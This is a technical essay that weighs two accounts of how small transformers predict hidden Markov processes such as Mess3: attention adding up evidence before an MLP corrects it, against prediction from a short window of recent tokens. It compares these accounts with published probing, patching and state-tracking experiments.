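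Suppose we know that token z appeared n steps ago, and nothing else. Immediately after z, the belief was

b_z = πT^(z) / (πT^(z) **1**).

We don't know the tokens since then, so we average over them by multiplying by T once per step. The belief now is b_z Tⁿ, and knowing about z has changed it by b_z Tⁿ − π. The constrained update adds up these changes for all d tokens in the context:

r = π + Σ (b_z Tⁿ − π), with n running from 0 for the newest token to d − 1 for the oldest.

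Each correction is exact if its token is the only one known. The errors come from adding the corrections together, because each one doesn't account for the other tokens.

### The spectral form

In Mess3, T has 1 − 2x on the diagonal and x everywhere else. It is therefore (1 − 3x) times the identity matrix plus x times a matrix of ones. The entries of b_z − π sum to zero, so the matrix of ones turns this vector into zero, and all that T does to it is multiply it by

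λ = 1 − 3x.

If we write c_z for b_z − π, the constrained update becomes

r = π + Σ λⁿ c_z.

A token n steps back has the weight λⁿ, whatever the token is and whatever came after it.

The number λ is an eigenvalue of T, a factor by which T stretches or shrinks certain vectors without turning them. Every matrix of moves also has the eigenvalue 1, whose eigenvector is the stationary distribution π. The part of b_z Tⁿ along this eigenvector is always π, so it cancels the π that we subtract. If T has several other eigenvalues and is diagonalisable, each correction splits into one piece for each of them, and each piece fades at its own rate. Piotrowski and colleagues call this a spectral algorithm.

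### How far the sum is from the exact belief

With α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, λ is 0.55 and c_0 is (0.267, −0.133, −0.133). After three 0s, the constrained belief in state A is

0.333 + 0.267 × (1 + 0.55 + 0.3025) = 0.827,

while the exact belief is 0.788.

| Tokens read | Constrained belief in A, B, C | Exact belief in A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 |
| 0 0 | 0.747, 0.127, 0.127 | 0.735, 0.133, 0.133 |
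| 0 0 0 | 0.827, 0.086, 0.086 | 0.788, 0.106, 0.106 |
| 0 without end | 0.926, 0.037, 0.037 | 0.818, 0.091, 0.091 |
| 0 1 | 0.347, 0.527, 0.127 | 0.316, 0.513, 0.171 |
| 1 without end, then 0 | 0.437, 0.526, 0.037 | 0.429, 0.429, 0.143 |

The sum is exact after one token and close after two, but its errors grow when many tokens agree. In the last row, it still ranks B above A, although the exact belief is evenly balanced between them.

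To see what the sum leaves out, write the current exact belief as 1/3 + δ(i) for each state i. Some algebra turns the exact Mess3 update into

η'(i) = [1/3 + λδ(i) + c(i) + 3λδ(i)c(i)] / [1 + 3λ Σ_j δ(j)c(j)],

where c is the correction for the new token. If we drop both terms that multiply δ by c, we get 1/3 + λδ(i) + c(i), which is the constrained update. So the approximation ignores any interaction between a new token and what the predictor already believes. This does little harm when tokens carry little information, because δ and c are then small and their product is smaller still. The next table shows the belief in A after an endless run of 0s, with x = 0.15 throughout.

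| α | Constrained belief in A | Exact belief in A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| 0.4 | 0.481 | 0.492 |
| 0.6 | 0.926 | 0.818 |
| 0.8 | 1.370 | 0.941 |

At α = 0.2, a 0 is evidence against A, so the belief falls. At α = 0.8, two 0s are enough to take the sum to 1.057, which is not a probability and lies outside the triangle of possible beliefs. For x = 0.15, the sum is certain to stay inside the triangle only if α lies between 0.183 and 0.633.

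All these figures use the belief b_z defined above, which is the correct posterior after one token. The February 2025 preprint of Piotrowski and colleagues also gives the formula in a second form, which rescales every row of T^(z) to sum to one before multiplying by π. The two forms are not equivalent for Mess3, although the preprint presents them as such. After a single 0, the second form gives a belief in A of 0.522, where Bayes' rule gives 0.6. Rescaling the rows discards the evidence that the token provides about the previous state, since a process in state A emits a 0 with probability 0.48, and one in B or C with probability 0.26. Because Mess3 is symmetric, both corrections point in the same direction, and the second form's is 0.71 times as long. The two forms therefore produce the same fractal at different sizes, and a comparison that allows for rescaling gives the same result for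 both.

A fixed weighted sum can be more accurate than the constrained update. Neighbouring tokens in Mess3 often come from the same hidden state, so their corrections partly repeat the same information, and the constrained update counts it twice. Given a long past, the weighted sum with the lowest mean squared error starts with a slightly smaller correction and multiplies it by about 0.47 for each token further back, compared with 0.55 in the constrained update. After an endless run of 0s it gives 0.807, much closer to the exact 0.818. If attention were trained to produce the most accurate belief by itself, we would expect its weights to decay faster than the constrained update's.

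### How attention can carry out the sum

Attention weights must be non-negative and sum to one, and every later position reads the same value vector from position s. If a linear map takes the residual stream to the plane of the belief triangle, and attention computes the constrained update in that plane, Piotrowski and colleagues show that three things follow for Mess3:

- The weight on a given token shrinks by the factor λ with each further step, so A(d + 1, s) = λA(d, s) for every d after s.
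- Value vectors for the same token are parallel and point along c_z. They are longer at positions that receive less attention from the next position.
- The token embeddings lie along the same directions.

It's not obvious that weights that sum to one can also decay at a fixed rate, since early positions have few tokens to share the attention. But there is a pattern that meets all the conditions exactly. With λ = 0.55 it is:

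| Position | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 | Weight on token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | – | – |
| 3 | 0.303 | 0.248 | 0.45 | – |
| 4 | 0.166 | 0.136 | 0.248 | 0.45 |

In each column of the attention matrix, the weight is multiplied by 0.55 from one row to the next, and every row sums to one. The first token gets an unusually large weight, so its value vector must be shorter to compensate. The value vector is c_z at the first position and c_z/0.45 at all later positions. At position 2, attention produces 0.55 times the first correction plus the full second correction (0.45 × 1/0.45 = 1), as the formula requires. The embeddings don't need to contribute anything in the plane.

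The trained networks look much like this. Their value vectors form three clusters, one per token, at the corners of a triangle, and the embeddings lie close to its centre. The weight that position 2 gives to position 1 is much larger than the weight any later position gives to the one just before it, and the first value vector is correspondingly short.

### Tests on trained networks

Piotrowski and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on about 15 million tokens for each pair of values of α and x. They then ran every possible sequence of up to ten tokens through the trained networks and recorded the residual stream between attention and the MLP, and again after the MLP.

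PCA of the activations before the MLP gave a fractal that closely resembled the one the constrained update predicts, rather than the fractal of exact Mess3 beliefs. After the MLP, the activations resembled the exact beliefs. Agreement found by PCA is more informative than a good fit by a probe because PCA, unlike a probe, isn't fitted to the correct beliefs.

The attention weights depended almost entirely on distance rather than on which tokens were present, and fell off at roughly λⁿ. This is the weakest of the tests, because the researchers adopted the assumption that attention carries out the constrained update after seeing this decay, and partly because of it. Their predictions about the value vectors and embeddings, which they derived from that assumption, are better evidence. The measurements matched these predictions, except that the embeddings at the first two positions lay along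 the predicted directions but pointed the opposite way. Piotrowski and colleagues say they don't yet know why.

The most demanding test uses values of x above 1/3, for which λ is negative. At x = 0.5 the process never stays in the same state, and λ is −0.5. A 0 at the current position is evidence for A, but a 0 one step back is evidence against A, because the process must have left the state it was in. A 0 two steps back is evidence for A again. The weights the formula requires therefore alternate in sign, but attention weights can't be negative. The value vector can't supply the sign either, because the sign depends on the distance to the position attending to it, and the value vector is the same for all such positions.

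One attention head should therefore fail at x = 0.5, and two should succeed if their value vectors for the same token point in opposite directions. For example, one head could attend to tokens at even distances and the other to tokens at odd distances. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the single-head network predicted worse and formed an incomplete version of the belief geometry. When they added a second head, the two heads' value vectors pointed in opposite directions, and the difference between the heads' contributions followed the alternating pattern. A single layer with two heads predicted well at all the settings they tested.

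This is good evidence that attention in these networks adds up separate contributions, since a theory of what the data require correctly predicted how many heads the network needs. But it doesn't distinguish the constrained update from other additive rules, because any fixed weighted sum would need negative weights on this process. That includes a linear predictor over a window of recent tokens, which Dai and colleagues compare with a one-layer transformer. The rate of decay distinguishes the rules better. At α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, a decay close to 0.55 favours the constrained update over the sum with the lowest squared error, which decays at 0.47.

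### Where the fit weakens

According to Piotrowski and colleagues, the constrained update closely matches the activations before the MLP for α between 0.2 and 0.6, and the deviations grow gradually outside that range. They leave the reason open. At x = 0.15, the sum stays inside the belief triangle for α between 0.183 and 0.633, which is nearly the same range. This may be a coincidence, since nothing forces the residual stream to stay inside a triangle. But outside the range, tokens carry a lot of information and the product terms that the sum ignores become large, so departing from the sum would help a network more.

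The formula also predicts that, for a given x, the constrained fractal in Mess3 has the same shape at every α, even though the shape formed by the exact beliefs varies greatly with α. This is because α affects only the length of the corrections, and their direction if α is below 1/3. If the theory held everywhere, attention would do the same thing however informative the tokens were, and the MLP would make all the adjustments.

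The evidence that the predicted fractals match the observed ones comes mainly from plots for four combinations of α and x, and Simplex describes the match as good but not perfect. When the first layer has many heads, individual weights no longer match the formula in detail, because the heads can divide the same sum in many ways.

### What the MLP does

The MLP must turn the constrained belief into the exact one using only the vector at its own position. After three 0s, for example, it should turn 0.827 into 0.788. Piotrowski and colleagues give no formula for this change, but describe it as a continuous, nonlinear warping that stretches some regions and compresses others while keeping distinct regions apart.

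Overlap within the constrained fractal suggests that the warping can't happen in the plane alone. Each token shrinks the fractal by λ and shifts it towards one of three corners. When λ is above 1/2, as it is here, the three shrunken copies overlap, so histories with different exact beliefs can end up at almost the same point. One example is the sequence 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 and its mirror image, 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1. Their constrained beliefs are 0.480 and 0.482 in A, and 0.482 and 0.480 in B. Their exact beliefs in A are 0.442 and 0.413, and no smooth map of the plane can separate the two histories.

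The network may use other dimensions of the residual stream, though. Knowing the newest token would be enough to separate the two sequences. At these settings, two directions account for 89 per cent of the variation after attention and a third for another 10 per cent, so there is measurable activity outside the plane. It isn't yet known whether that activity holds the newest token, or whether the MLP uses it. Ignoring the overlap would also change the probability of the next 0 by less than 0.01 in this example, and a plot in which the final fractal looks right can't show whether the network corrects errors of this size.

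It is also unclear why training leads to this division of labour, since attention could have forgotten faster and passed on a more accurate belief. A likely explanation is that the loss depends only on the MLP's output, so the belief attention passes on can be inaccurate as long as the MLP can correct it.

### Processes with more interaction between tokens

Mess3 suits the constrained update because an old token keeps roughly the same meaning whatever comes after it. Two of the processes from the earlier experiments lack this property, and working out the constrained update for them shows how much of the full Bayesian update it can miss.

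In Random-Random-XOR, a single 0 only moves probability from "the first bit was 1" to "the first bit was 0". If we don't know the token after that 0, both states lead to "the next token must be 0" and "the next token must be 1" with equal probability, so the correction is exactly zero one step later. Every token except the newest therefore drops out of the sum, and what remains always gives 0 and 1 equal probability. The exact belief after two 0s instead gives another 0 a probability of 2/3. A sum of single-token corrections can't represent this because the regularity lies entirely in combinations of tokens.

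The constrained update is almost as inaccurate for the Bloch Walk. A 2 or a 3 reverses the sign of an earlier 0's contribution to b_z, so the effects of the four possible next tokens nearly cancel, and on average only 2 per cent of the contribution remains. The constrained value of b_z after two 0s is therefore 0.280, but the exact value is 0.511.

The transformers in those experiments represented the exact geometry of both processes, so the constrained update can't describe their overall computation, though it might still describe part of their first layer. In the July 2025 ICML version of their paper, Piotrowski and colleagues extend the analysis to networks with several layers and report that later layers refine the first layer's output.

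Removing attention from later layers can greatly increase a transformer's error. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) tested a deeper transformer on hidden Markov models. At the training length of 20 tokens, its error was close to zero. A variant without attention in the top two layers had an error about 21 times as large at that length, and more than 60 times as large at 50 tokens. So the later layers of that network do more than correct each position separately, though this result doesn't show what they compute.

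A related division of labour appears in a different task. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, trained 45 very small transformers on groups of three tokens in random order. One token stands for a cause with two possible values, and the other two stand for effects that each match the cause with probability p = 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context. The cause stays the same within a group, so the exact update is a sum of log-odds, to which each effect contributes plus or minus log(p/(1 − p)). With p = 0.8, one effect gives a belief of 0.8 and two that agree give 0.941, while adding each effect's correction to the probability itself would give 1.1.

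Mohammadpour and Franke found that attention combines the token embeddings into a coordinate that shows which value of the cause the evidence favours. The network's final normalisation step then turns this coordinate into an approximate posterior. As in Mess3, attention adds up the evidence, and a nonlinear step at each position completes the update. But here that step is the normalisation, so the MLP's role in Mess3 may not carry over to other tasks.

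### The dual filter

A sum over tokens doesn't have to be an approximation. Chang and Mehta (2025), in *Dual Filter*, prove that the exact posterior of an HMM can always take the form

constant + Σ (weight of token t) × (code for token t),

as long as each weight may depend on the tokens before t. With two possible tokens, the codes are simply +1 and −1.

Consider a hidden bit that never changes and tokens that each match it with probability 0.8. After three tokens, the exact belief that the bit is 1 equals

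0.5 ± 0.196 ± 0.196 ± w,

with a plus for every 1 and a minus for every 0. If the first two tokens agree, w is 0.092, and if they differ, w is 0.3. The sequence 1 1 1 gives 0.985 and the sequence 1 0 1 gives 0.8, as Bayes' rule requires. The third token counts for less when the first two have already settled the matter. The constrained update can't do this, because its weights depend only on distance.

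The difficulty is finding the weights. Chang and Mehta treat them as the solution to an optimal control problem, in which one chooses each weight to minimise the mean squared error of the final estimate. The best weight at each step turns out to depend on the exact belief at that step, which is what we wanted to compute in the first place. Their way round this circle is a map that takes a guess at the belief for every position and returns a better one:

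1. Begin with a belief at each position based on that position's token alone.
2. Work backwards from the last token to the first, using the current guesses to calculate a weight for each token.
3. Add up the weighted tokens to get a new belief at every position.
4. Repeat with the new beliefs as the guesses.

The map returns the guesses unchanged if they are already the exact beliefs, so the exact posterior is a fixed point. One pass through the map corresponds to one transformer layer. Both take in and return one vector per position, and in both cases the prediction comes from the last layer's vectors. The amount of computation in a pass doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary.

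Chang and Mehta say that they aren't trying to model a transformer, and their map differs from one in several ways. It needs the HMM's transition matrix, which has no counterpart in a transformer. Its weights come from a control formula instead of a comparison of queries and keys. Its backward pass goes through the tokens one after another, so a layer of this kind isn't parallel across positions as attention is. Chang and Mehta also prove that the posterior is a fixed point, but not that repeated passes always lead to it, and they leave that analysis to future work.

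Their simulations help explain when fixed weights are good enough. The HMM had 384 hidden states and 65 tokens, and they varied how quickly it forgets its past, measured by the size of the second-largest eigenvalue. At 0.3, only the most recent tokens had any weight, and the weights were almost the same for ten different sequences, so a fixed weighted sum would have worked well. At 0.9, the weights reached much further back and varied more between sequences. Mess3, at 0.55, lies between these cases.

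Chang and Mehta also trained a six-layer transformer on sequences from HMMs of this size in which the hidden state moves round a fixed cycle. The results depended on the randomly chosen token probabilities, and the network did well when only a few tokens were likely to come next. In one case the largest error in any token's probability was near 1 after the first layer and fell to between 0.1 and 0.0001 by the last. In another, the error stayed high through all six layers, so several layers of attention don't guarantee a good approximation to the exact update.

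## The view that transformers use a window of recent tokens

Dai and colleagues argue that language models predict the output of an HMM from a short window of recent tokens instead of carrying out the optimal step-by-step belief update, even when a longer memory would reduce the loss. A finite-window predictor of this kind computes its output from only the last n tokens.

### Predicting from the last n tokens

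We can write a token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that token's place and 0s elsewhere. We can then describe a window of n tokens from a vocabulary of N in two ways. The linear description stacks the n one-hot vectors into one list of nN numbers. The tabular description takes their tensor product, which has Nⁿ entries, one for each possible window. All of these are 0 except the entry for the window that occurred. With N = 3 and n = 8, the linear description has 24 numbers and the tabular one has 6,561.

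Dai and colleagues prove that the optimal next-token distribution is always a matrix times the tabular vector. If b is the belief just before the window, the probability of token x is

Pr(x | past) = b T^(x₁) … T^(xₙ) T^(x) **1** / (b T^(x₁) … T^(xₙ) **1**).

For a given b, this formula assigns a list of N probabilities to each possible window. These lists are the columns of the matrix, and the tabular vector selects the column for the current window.

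The matrix in the lemma depends on b, which depends on every token before the window, so it changes from one step to the next. The lemma therefore doesn't show that a window is enough, and with n = 1 it only restates the belief update. A predictor that uses only the window must use the same matrix at every step. If it replaces b with the stationary distribution π, for example, it applies Bayes' rule exactly to the last n tokens and ignores the rest. Its accuracy depends on how quickly the influence of earlier tokens fades.

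A transformer can build both descriptions. Each of n attention heads can copy the token at a different distance, which gives the linear description. An MLP can then produce the tabular one. For each possible window, it counts how many of the n tokens match, subtracts n − 1 and replaces negative results with 0, so the result is 1 for a complete match and 0 otherwise. Without this nonlinear step, the network can only give each token at each distance a fixed score and add up the scores, which works well only if the table is close to such a sum.

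### A one-layer network

Dai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a single HMM with three states and three tokens. Its transitions had 25 per cent of the maximum entropy and its emissions had 75 per cent, so the state changed rarely and the tokens were noisy. One layer with one attention head and a 64-dimensional residual stream was enough to learn it. In a related test with twelve tokens, using up to 24 layers did not improve the results.

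The researchers fitted a linear probe that recovers the last n tokens from the residual stream after attention, and combined it with the best linear window predictor. They compared the result with the network's learned linear map from the residual stream to the token scores. The difference between the two shrank as n grew and levelled off at about n = 6, and at n = 8 they were almost identical. Most of the attention weight fell on the last six tokens.

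This is good evidence that attention collects recent tokens, but the network as a whole isn't a linear predictor. Its final predictions had a cosine similarity of about 1.0 with the tabular predictor at every window length, while their similarity to the linear predictor fell to about 0.97 for longer windows. After attention, the linear description scored higher, at 0.95 against 0.76 for the tabular one. The 0.76 means little, since 64 numbers can't linearly encode the 81 or more independent entries of a tabular description with n ≥ 4. Dai and colleagues conclude that attention assembles a sum over tokens and the MLP turns it into the tabular prediction. Piotrowski and colleagues found the same two steps in Mess3.

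The width of the window suggests which sum attention computes. A symmetric HMM with these entropies has λ ≈ 0.91, and its tokens match the state with probability 0.70. The constrained update would place 44 per cent of its weight on the last six tokens. The weighted sum with the lowest mean squared error decays by a factor of 0.74 per token and places 84 per cent of its weight on those six, which fits the reported attention pattern better. The comparison is rough because the HMM may not have been symmetric.

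One of the other results doesn't fit the idea that the window follows the process's memory. Dai and colleagues report that the window widened as the entropy of the transitions rose, and they attribute this to slower mixing. But by their own definition, higher entropy means faster mixing, so old tokens should matter less and the window should narrow. Either the explanation or the labelling of the runs seems to be reversed. Noisier emissions also widened the window, as expected.

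### Twelve pretrained models and 75 processes

A pretrained language model has a harder task because it must infer the process from the sequence itself. Dai and colleagues tested 12 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and no extra training. They used 75 HMMs with four hidden states, combining five levels of transition entropy, five levels of emission entropy and vocabularies of two, four or eight tokens. For each HMM, they ran 4,096 sequences and examined the predictions after 4 to 4,096 tokens.

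With more context, the predictions generally approached those of the exact belief update with the true matrices. The Qwen models did so most consistently, while the OLMo models got markedly worse from about 1,000 tokens on. The researchers also compared the models with methods that, like them, have to learn from the sequence:

- linear and tabular window predictors
- spectral methods, which estimate token matrices from the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and triples, then use them to update a belief
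- the Baum–Welch algorithm, which fits a complete HMM by repeated re-estimation and then updates a belief.

No method matched the language models across all processes and context lengths. Dai and colleagues ruled out only Baum–Welch, because it predicts well after very few tokens and the language models need many more. This shows that the language models learn the process more slowly, but they may still use a belief once they have learned it. The comparison therefore does not rule out either window predictors or a method that updates beliefs.

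### Probing and patching a language model

Dai and colleagues examined the activations of one of the models, Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers and a 2,048-dimensional residual stream. They reduced the activations at each layer to their leading principal components and fitted a linear probe to these components. For a three-state HMM, 243 components were enough to recover the exact belief almost perfectly from layer 1 onwards. The points formed a fractal like the one in the Mess3 experiments, but noisier.

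They then used activation patching, running pairs of sequences and replacing activations from one with activations from the other. If the prediction depends on the patched quantity, it should change to match the second sequence. They focused on two four-state processes. One changes state slowly and emits noisy tokens (λ = 0.9), so a good predictor must combine evidence over many tokens. The other changes state quickly and emits clear tokens (λ = 0.5), so the last token is nearly enough to predict the next one.

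Patching the exact belief changed the predictions in both processes, even when the researchers replaced only the directions the probe uses. In the slow process, patching failed at layers 0 to 2, although the belief was already easy to decode there. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the belief was decodable but patching had no effect.

Among the learned predictors, the linear window predictor with n = 4 had a stronger effect than the spectral belief or a bigram predictor, which uses only the last token. In the slow process, bigram predictions were easy to decode, but patching them had almost no effect. The model's outputs matched those of a linear window predictor by token 64, while the bigram and spectral predictors still matched less well at token 4,096.

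This is the main evidence for a window inside a language model, and it has two weaknesses. First, the researchers patched the window predictor's next-token scores. Changing the directions that encode a good next-token prediction will change the network's prediction, however the network arrived at it. Second, the belief-based rival was the spectral method, which needs a lot of data to estimate its matrices. Patching a poor estimate of the belief would have a weaker effect even in a network that updates beliefs.

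A further experiment in the same paper tested which positions hold the information. Replacing the full residual stream at the current position alone transferred the prediction almost completely. When the current position was left unchanged, replacing only the one before it had little effect, but with noisy emissions, replacing the previous four to six positions was often enough to transfer the prediction. The effect was strongest in later layers. If the network used only the last six tokens, replacing those tokens' vectors in the earliest layers should work just as well. The difference suggests that by the later layers, these positions contain information from earlier tokens.

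### Why the accounts are hard to separate

A window and a full belief give nearly the same predictions whenever older tokens lose their influence quickly. In Mess3 with α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, λ is 0.55, so in the constrained update a token eight steps back keeps 0.55⁸, or 0.8 per cent, of its original weight. In the exact update, the rate of decay depends on the tokens, but the result is similar. The table shows the prediction after a long run of 1s followed by n 0s. The window predictor starts from π and uses only the 0s.

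| Number of 0s, n | Probability of another 0, window of n tokens | Probability of another 0, full past |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3920 | 0.3543 |
| 2 | 0.4216 | 0.4037 |
| 3 | 0.4335 | 0.4265 |
| 6 | 0.4397 | 0.4394 |

By the sixth token, the difference is 0.0003, even though the tokens outside the window strongly favored another state. Training does almost nothing to correct an error that small. The early belief experiments also used contexts of only eight or ten tokens, so a window of eight covered all or most of the past.

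The two accounts also overlap mathematically. The constrained update is a fixed weighted sum over past tokens, so it is a linear window predictor with particular weights. A tabular predictor that starts from π is the exact belief update, cut off after n tokens. If a network's activations are close to a belief update, they will also be close to the corresponding window predictor, and vice versa.

The transformer trained on RRXOR can't have been a linear window predictor, for the same reason that it can't have relied on the constrained update alone. It could still have been a tabular predictor with a window of ten tokens. The window and belief-updating accounts differ mainly in how far back a token can be and still change the prediction.

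### Sequences longer than those in training

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra tested a transformer on longer sequences than it had seen in training. They generated each sequence from a new HMM with five states, five symbols and randomly drawn probabilities. An opening header encoded the HMM's transition and emission matrices. The transformer therefore couldn't rely on one fixed table and had to infer from the header how to use the tokens.

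The network had nine layers and 2.68 million parameters. The researchers trained it with 20 observations per sequence and tested it with 20, 30 and 50. The average gap between the entropy of its predictions and that of the exact ones was 0.000075 bits at length 20, 0.0125 bits at 30 and 0.0288 bits at 50. The researchers report that the error rises smoothly with position, with no break at 20, and call this strong evidence of a "position-independent recursive algorithm".

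The error rises more steeply than the averages show. Later tokens can't affect earlier predictions, so the first 20 predictions should be equally accurate in long and short sequences. We can therefore subtract their error and calculate the average error at the positions after them. The last column gives the same calculation for the variant without attention in its top two layers.

| Position | Error of the full network, bits | Error without attention in the top two layers, bits |
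|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 0.000075 | 0.0016 |
| 21 to 30 | about 0.037 | about 1.7 |
| 31 to 50 | about 0.053 | about 3.6 |

The full network's average error is about 500 times as large in the first ten positions after the training length as within it. In the next twenty positions, the error rises by less than 50%. Most of the loss of accuracy therefore comes soon after position 20, though the curve may have no visible break.

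Part of the reason may be that the network learned a separate vector for each position, and training at length 20 gives it no examples from which to learn the later ones. It still predicts fairly well, which suggests that its method depends little on absolute position. But a method that doesn't depend on position need not be recursive. A window predictor applies the same rule to the last n tokens wherever they are, and its error also levels off. Boyen and Koller's bound implies that the error of a recursive update with a small error at each step would level off too, in a process where the influence of past states fades.

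The influence of earlier tokens fades quickly in these HMMs. A rough calculation for random five-state matrices of this kind gives a second-largest eigenvalue of about 0.4 in magnitude, so a token's weight in the constrained update falls to 1 per cent after five steps. A window of ten tokens would therefore work almost as well at length 50 as at length 20. The network also can't process the whole sequence by performing one update per layer, because its nine layers allow only nine updates in a row.

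Beyond position 30, the variant without late attention has an error larger than log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, the entropy of a uniform guess among five symbols. That is possible only if it gives much of its probability to symbols outside the five. Training can therefore produce a solution that works only at the lengths used in training. The full network avoided this, but the result doesn't show how. The match with Bayes' rule also varies with the training set-up, since another transformer of nearly the same size, used to compare architectures, had an error of 0.049 bits at length 20.

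For a sharper test, an experimenter could use the header to supply the same network with matrices that have an eigenvalue of 0.95 or more, then check whether changing an early token has the right effect 40 steps later.

### What a fixed number of layers allows

Research on automata covers the case where old tokens remain important. In an automaton, the current state and the next token fully determine the next state. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that a transformer can simulate any automaton for T steps if its depth grows with log T. Their construction groups the state changes the way one can group a product of token matrices.

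For some automata, a fixed number of layers is enough for any length. In parity, for example, the state records whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Attention can add up the 1s, and a single MLP can find the remainder after division by two. More generally, a fixed depth is enough for the "solvable" automata, those built from memory cells and counters that wrap around. The others, such as the shell game with five cups, run into the TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ depth limit. Liu and colleagues found that trained transformers learn such shortcuts, but that the shortcuts often fail at lengths not in the training data.

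Later work looked for these methods inside trained networks. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained and fine-tuned language models to report the order of several objects after a series of rearrangements. They worked out what probing and patching would show if a network combined the rearrangements one at a time, all at once or in a tree. The networks consistently used one of two tree-like methods, one of which first determines whether the overall rearrangement is odd or even. They found no evidence of step-by-step updating.

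In the plain tree method, each position holds the combined effect of the last 2^l rearrangements after l layers. For an HMM, it would hold the product of the last 2^l token matrices. Such a network would apply Bayes' rule exactly, but only within a finite window that doubles with each layer. Four layers would cover 16 tokens, more than the ten-token contexts of the first Mess3 experiments. Mozer and colleagues interpret the results of those experiments similarly, as solutions for particular finite lengths in which one simpler function of all the tokens replaces a chain of updates. Probing for the matrix products as well as the belief could test whether this happens in Mess3.

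The limit becomes visible when every token matters equally. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers to multiply a sequence of randomly chosen elements of a finite group, where changing any one element, however early, changes the answer. Networks that had to answer at once did well only up to a certain length, which grew with the number of layers. Beyond that length, their accuracy fell to the best a shallow computation can reach, which for the hardest group in the study is no better than guessing. Networks that wrote down the running product after each element solved every length tested, from 8 to 128, because each step could start from the product already written.

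*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) separates four kinds of memory, modeled on what a computer program can do with a variable: set it once, overwrite it with a new value, change it using its old value (x = x + 5) or swap it with another variable. The researchers trained networks with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 updates and tested them on sequences of up to 64,000.

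Transformers learned the first two kinds well at the training lengths. A fixed window of six or eight tokens could hardly explain this, since the last change to a variable may be hundreds of tokens back. The result doesn't require belief updating either, because attention can look up the relevant assignment directly. On longer sequences, transformers without position information got worse immediately, while those with a common relative position encoding kept working up to about ten times the training length. With swaps, transformers didn't fully learn the task even at the training lengths. Recurrent networks called Gated DeltaNets learned all four kinds and handled longer sequences perfectly on the first three.

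Much larger models have similar limits. The same study tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four did well when the program only set or overwrote variables. When updates depended on old values or involved swaps, their accuracy fell to chance at some point between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

Earlier work found that transformers tend to generalise to longer strings on languages in C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting, and to fail on others. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, identify exactly which regular languages belong to C-RASP. Regular languages are the sets of strings that an automaton with finitely many states can recognise. Parity is outside C-RASP, and so is the flip-flop, which requires remembering only the most recent of two symbols across any number of neutral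 ones. A network can therefore have enough layers to track a state exactly and still not learn a rule that works at every length.

These results make it unlikely that an ordinary transformer updates its beliefs recursively without limit. They don't rule out accurate belief updating over a limited range, which is all a process such as Mess3 requires.

### A process whose old tokens never lose relevance

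To distinguish the window account from the Bayesian one, an experiment needs a process in which the hidden state stays uncertain and old tokens keep affecting the prediction. In automata, old tokens can keep affecting the prediction, but the tokens usually determine the state with certainty. A fixed hidden bit observed through noise meets both requirements, but the exact Bayesian update then consists of adding log-odds, so the experiment can't distinguish belief updating from adding up evidence from each token.

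A small change to that process works better. Suppose each token shows whether the hidden bit has just flipped, which it does half the time, and one token in fifty also carries a reading that is right with probability 0.8. After one reading, the correct belief is 0.8 for one value. A second reading that agrees, after allowing for the flips in between, raises it to 0.941, however many tokens separate the two. A window of eight tokens contains no reading about 85 per cent of the time, and a predictor limited to that window then gives both values equal probability. The constrained update also fails, because a reading gives no information about the bit one step later unless the flips are known. Its λ is therefore 0, although the exact belief keeps all the old evidence.

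A transformer with a fixed number of layers could still solve this version. It could compute the parity of the flips up to each position, use that parity to correct the sign of each reading, and add up the results. That shortcut does not work for tracking a ball under one of five cups from visible swaps and occasional unreliable glimpses of the ball. Each swap rearranges the belief about where the ball is, each glimpse reweights it, and the effect of an old glimpse depends on every swap since.

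The accounts then predict different results as the number of layers changes. A window of recent tokens should reach back about as far in a deep network as in a shallow one. If the network combines updates in a tree, its reach should roughly double with each added layer, up to the length of the training sequences. If it applies one update per layer, it should gain only one swap with each added layer. The group problems of He and colleagues come close to this design, but their answer is a definite product, not a graded belief that the network must form to predict the next token.

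## Whether a belief that can be decoded is used

Most of the evidence for beliefs inside transformers comes from probes, which can't show that the network's later steps depend on those beliefs. Dai and colleagues found that later computation in a language model bypassed information that was easy to decode in early layers. If nothing in a network uses a decodable belief, the belief is a by-product and doesn't explain how the network predicts.

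### Reading the belief off the output

In Mess3, a probe can succeed simply because the network predicts well. With α = 0.6, x = 0.15 and a belief of p in state A,

Pr(next token is 0) = 0.26 + 0.22p,

so p = (Pr(next token is 0) − 0.26)/0.22. Any accurate predictor of Mess3 therefore has the belief in its output, even if it is a huge lookup table of past contexts.

The output scores are log-probabilities, so their relation to the belief isn't exactly linear, but it is very close. The belief in A always stays between 1/11 and 9/11, so the probability of a 0 stays between 0.28 and 0.44, and the logarithm is nearly straight over such a short range. The formula

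belief in a state ≈ 1/3 + 1.56 × (score of that state's token − average of the three scores)

is never wrong by more than 0.02.

| Tokens read | Exact belief in A | Belief in A from the output scores alone |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.598 |
| 0 0 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 0 0 0 | 0.788 | 0.776 |
| 0 without end | 0.818 | 0.803 |
| 0 1 | 0.316 | 0.322 |
| 1 0 | 0.513 | 0.515 |

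A probe on the last layer could find this formula and draw a convincing fractal, only slightly bent.

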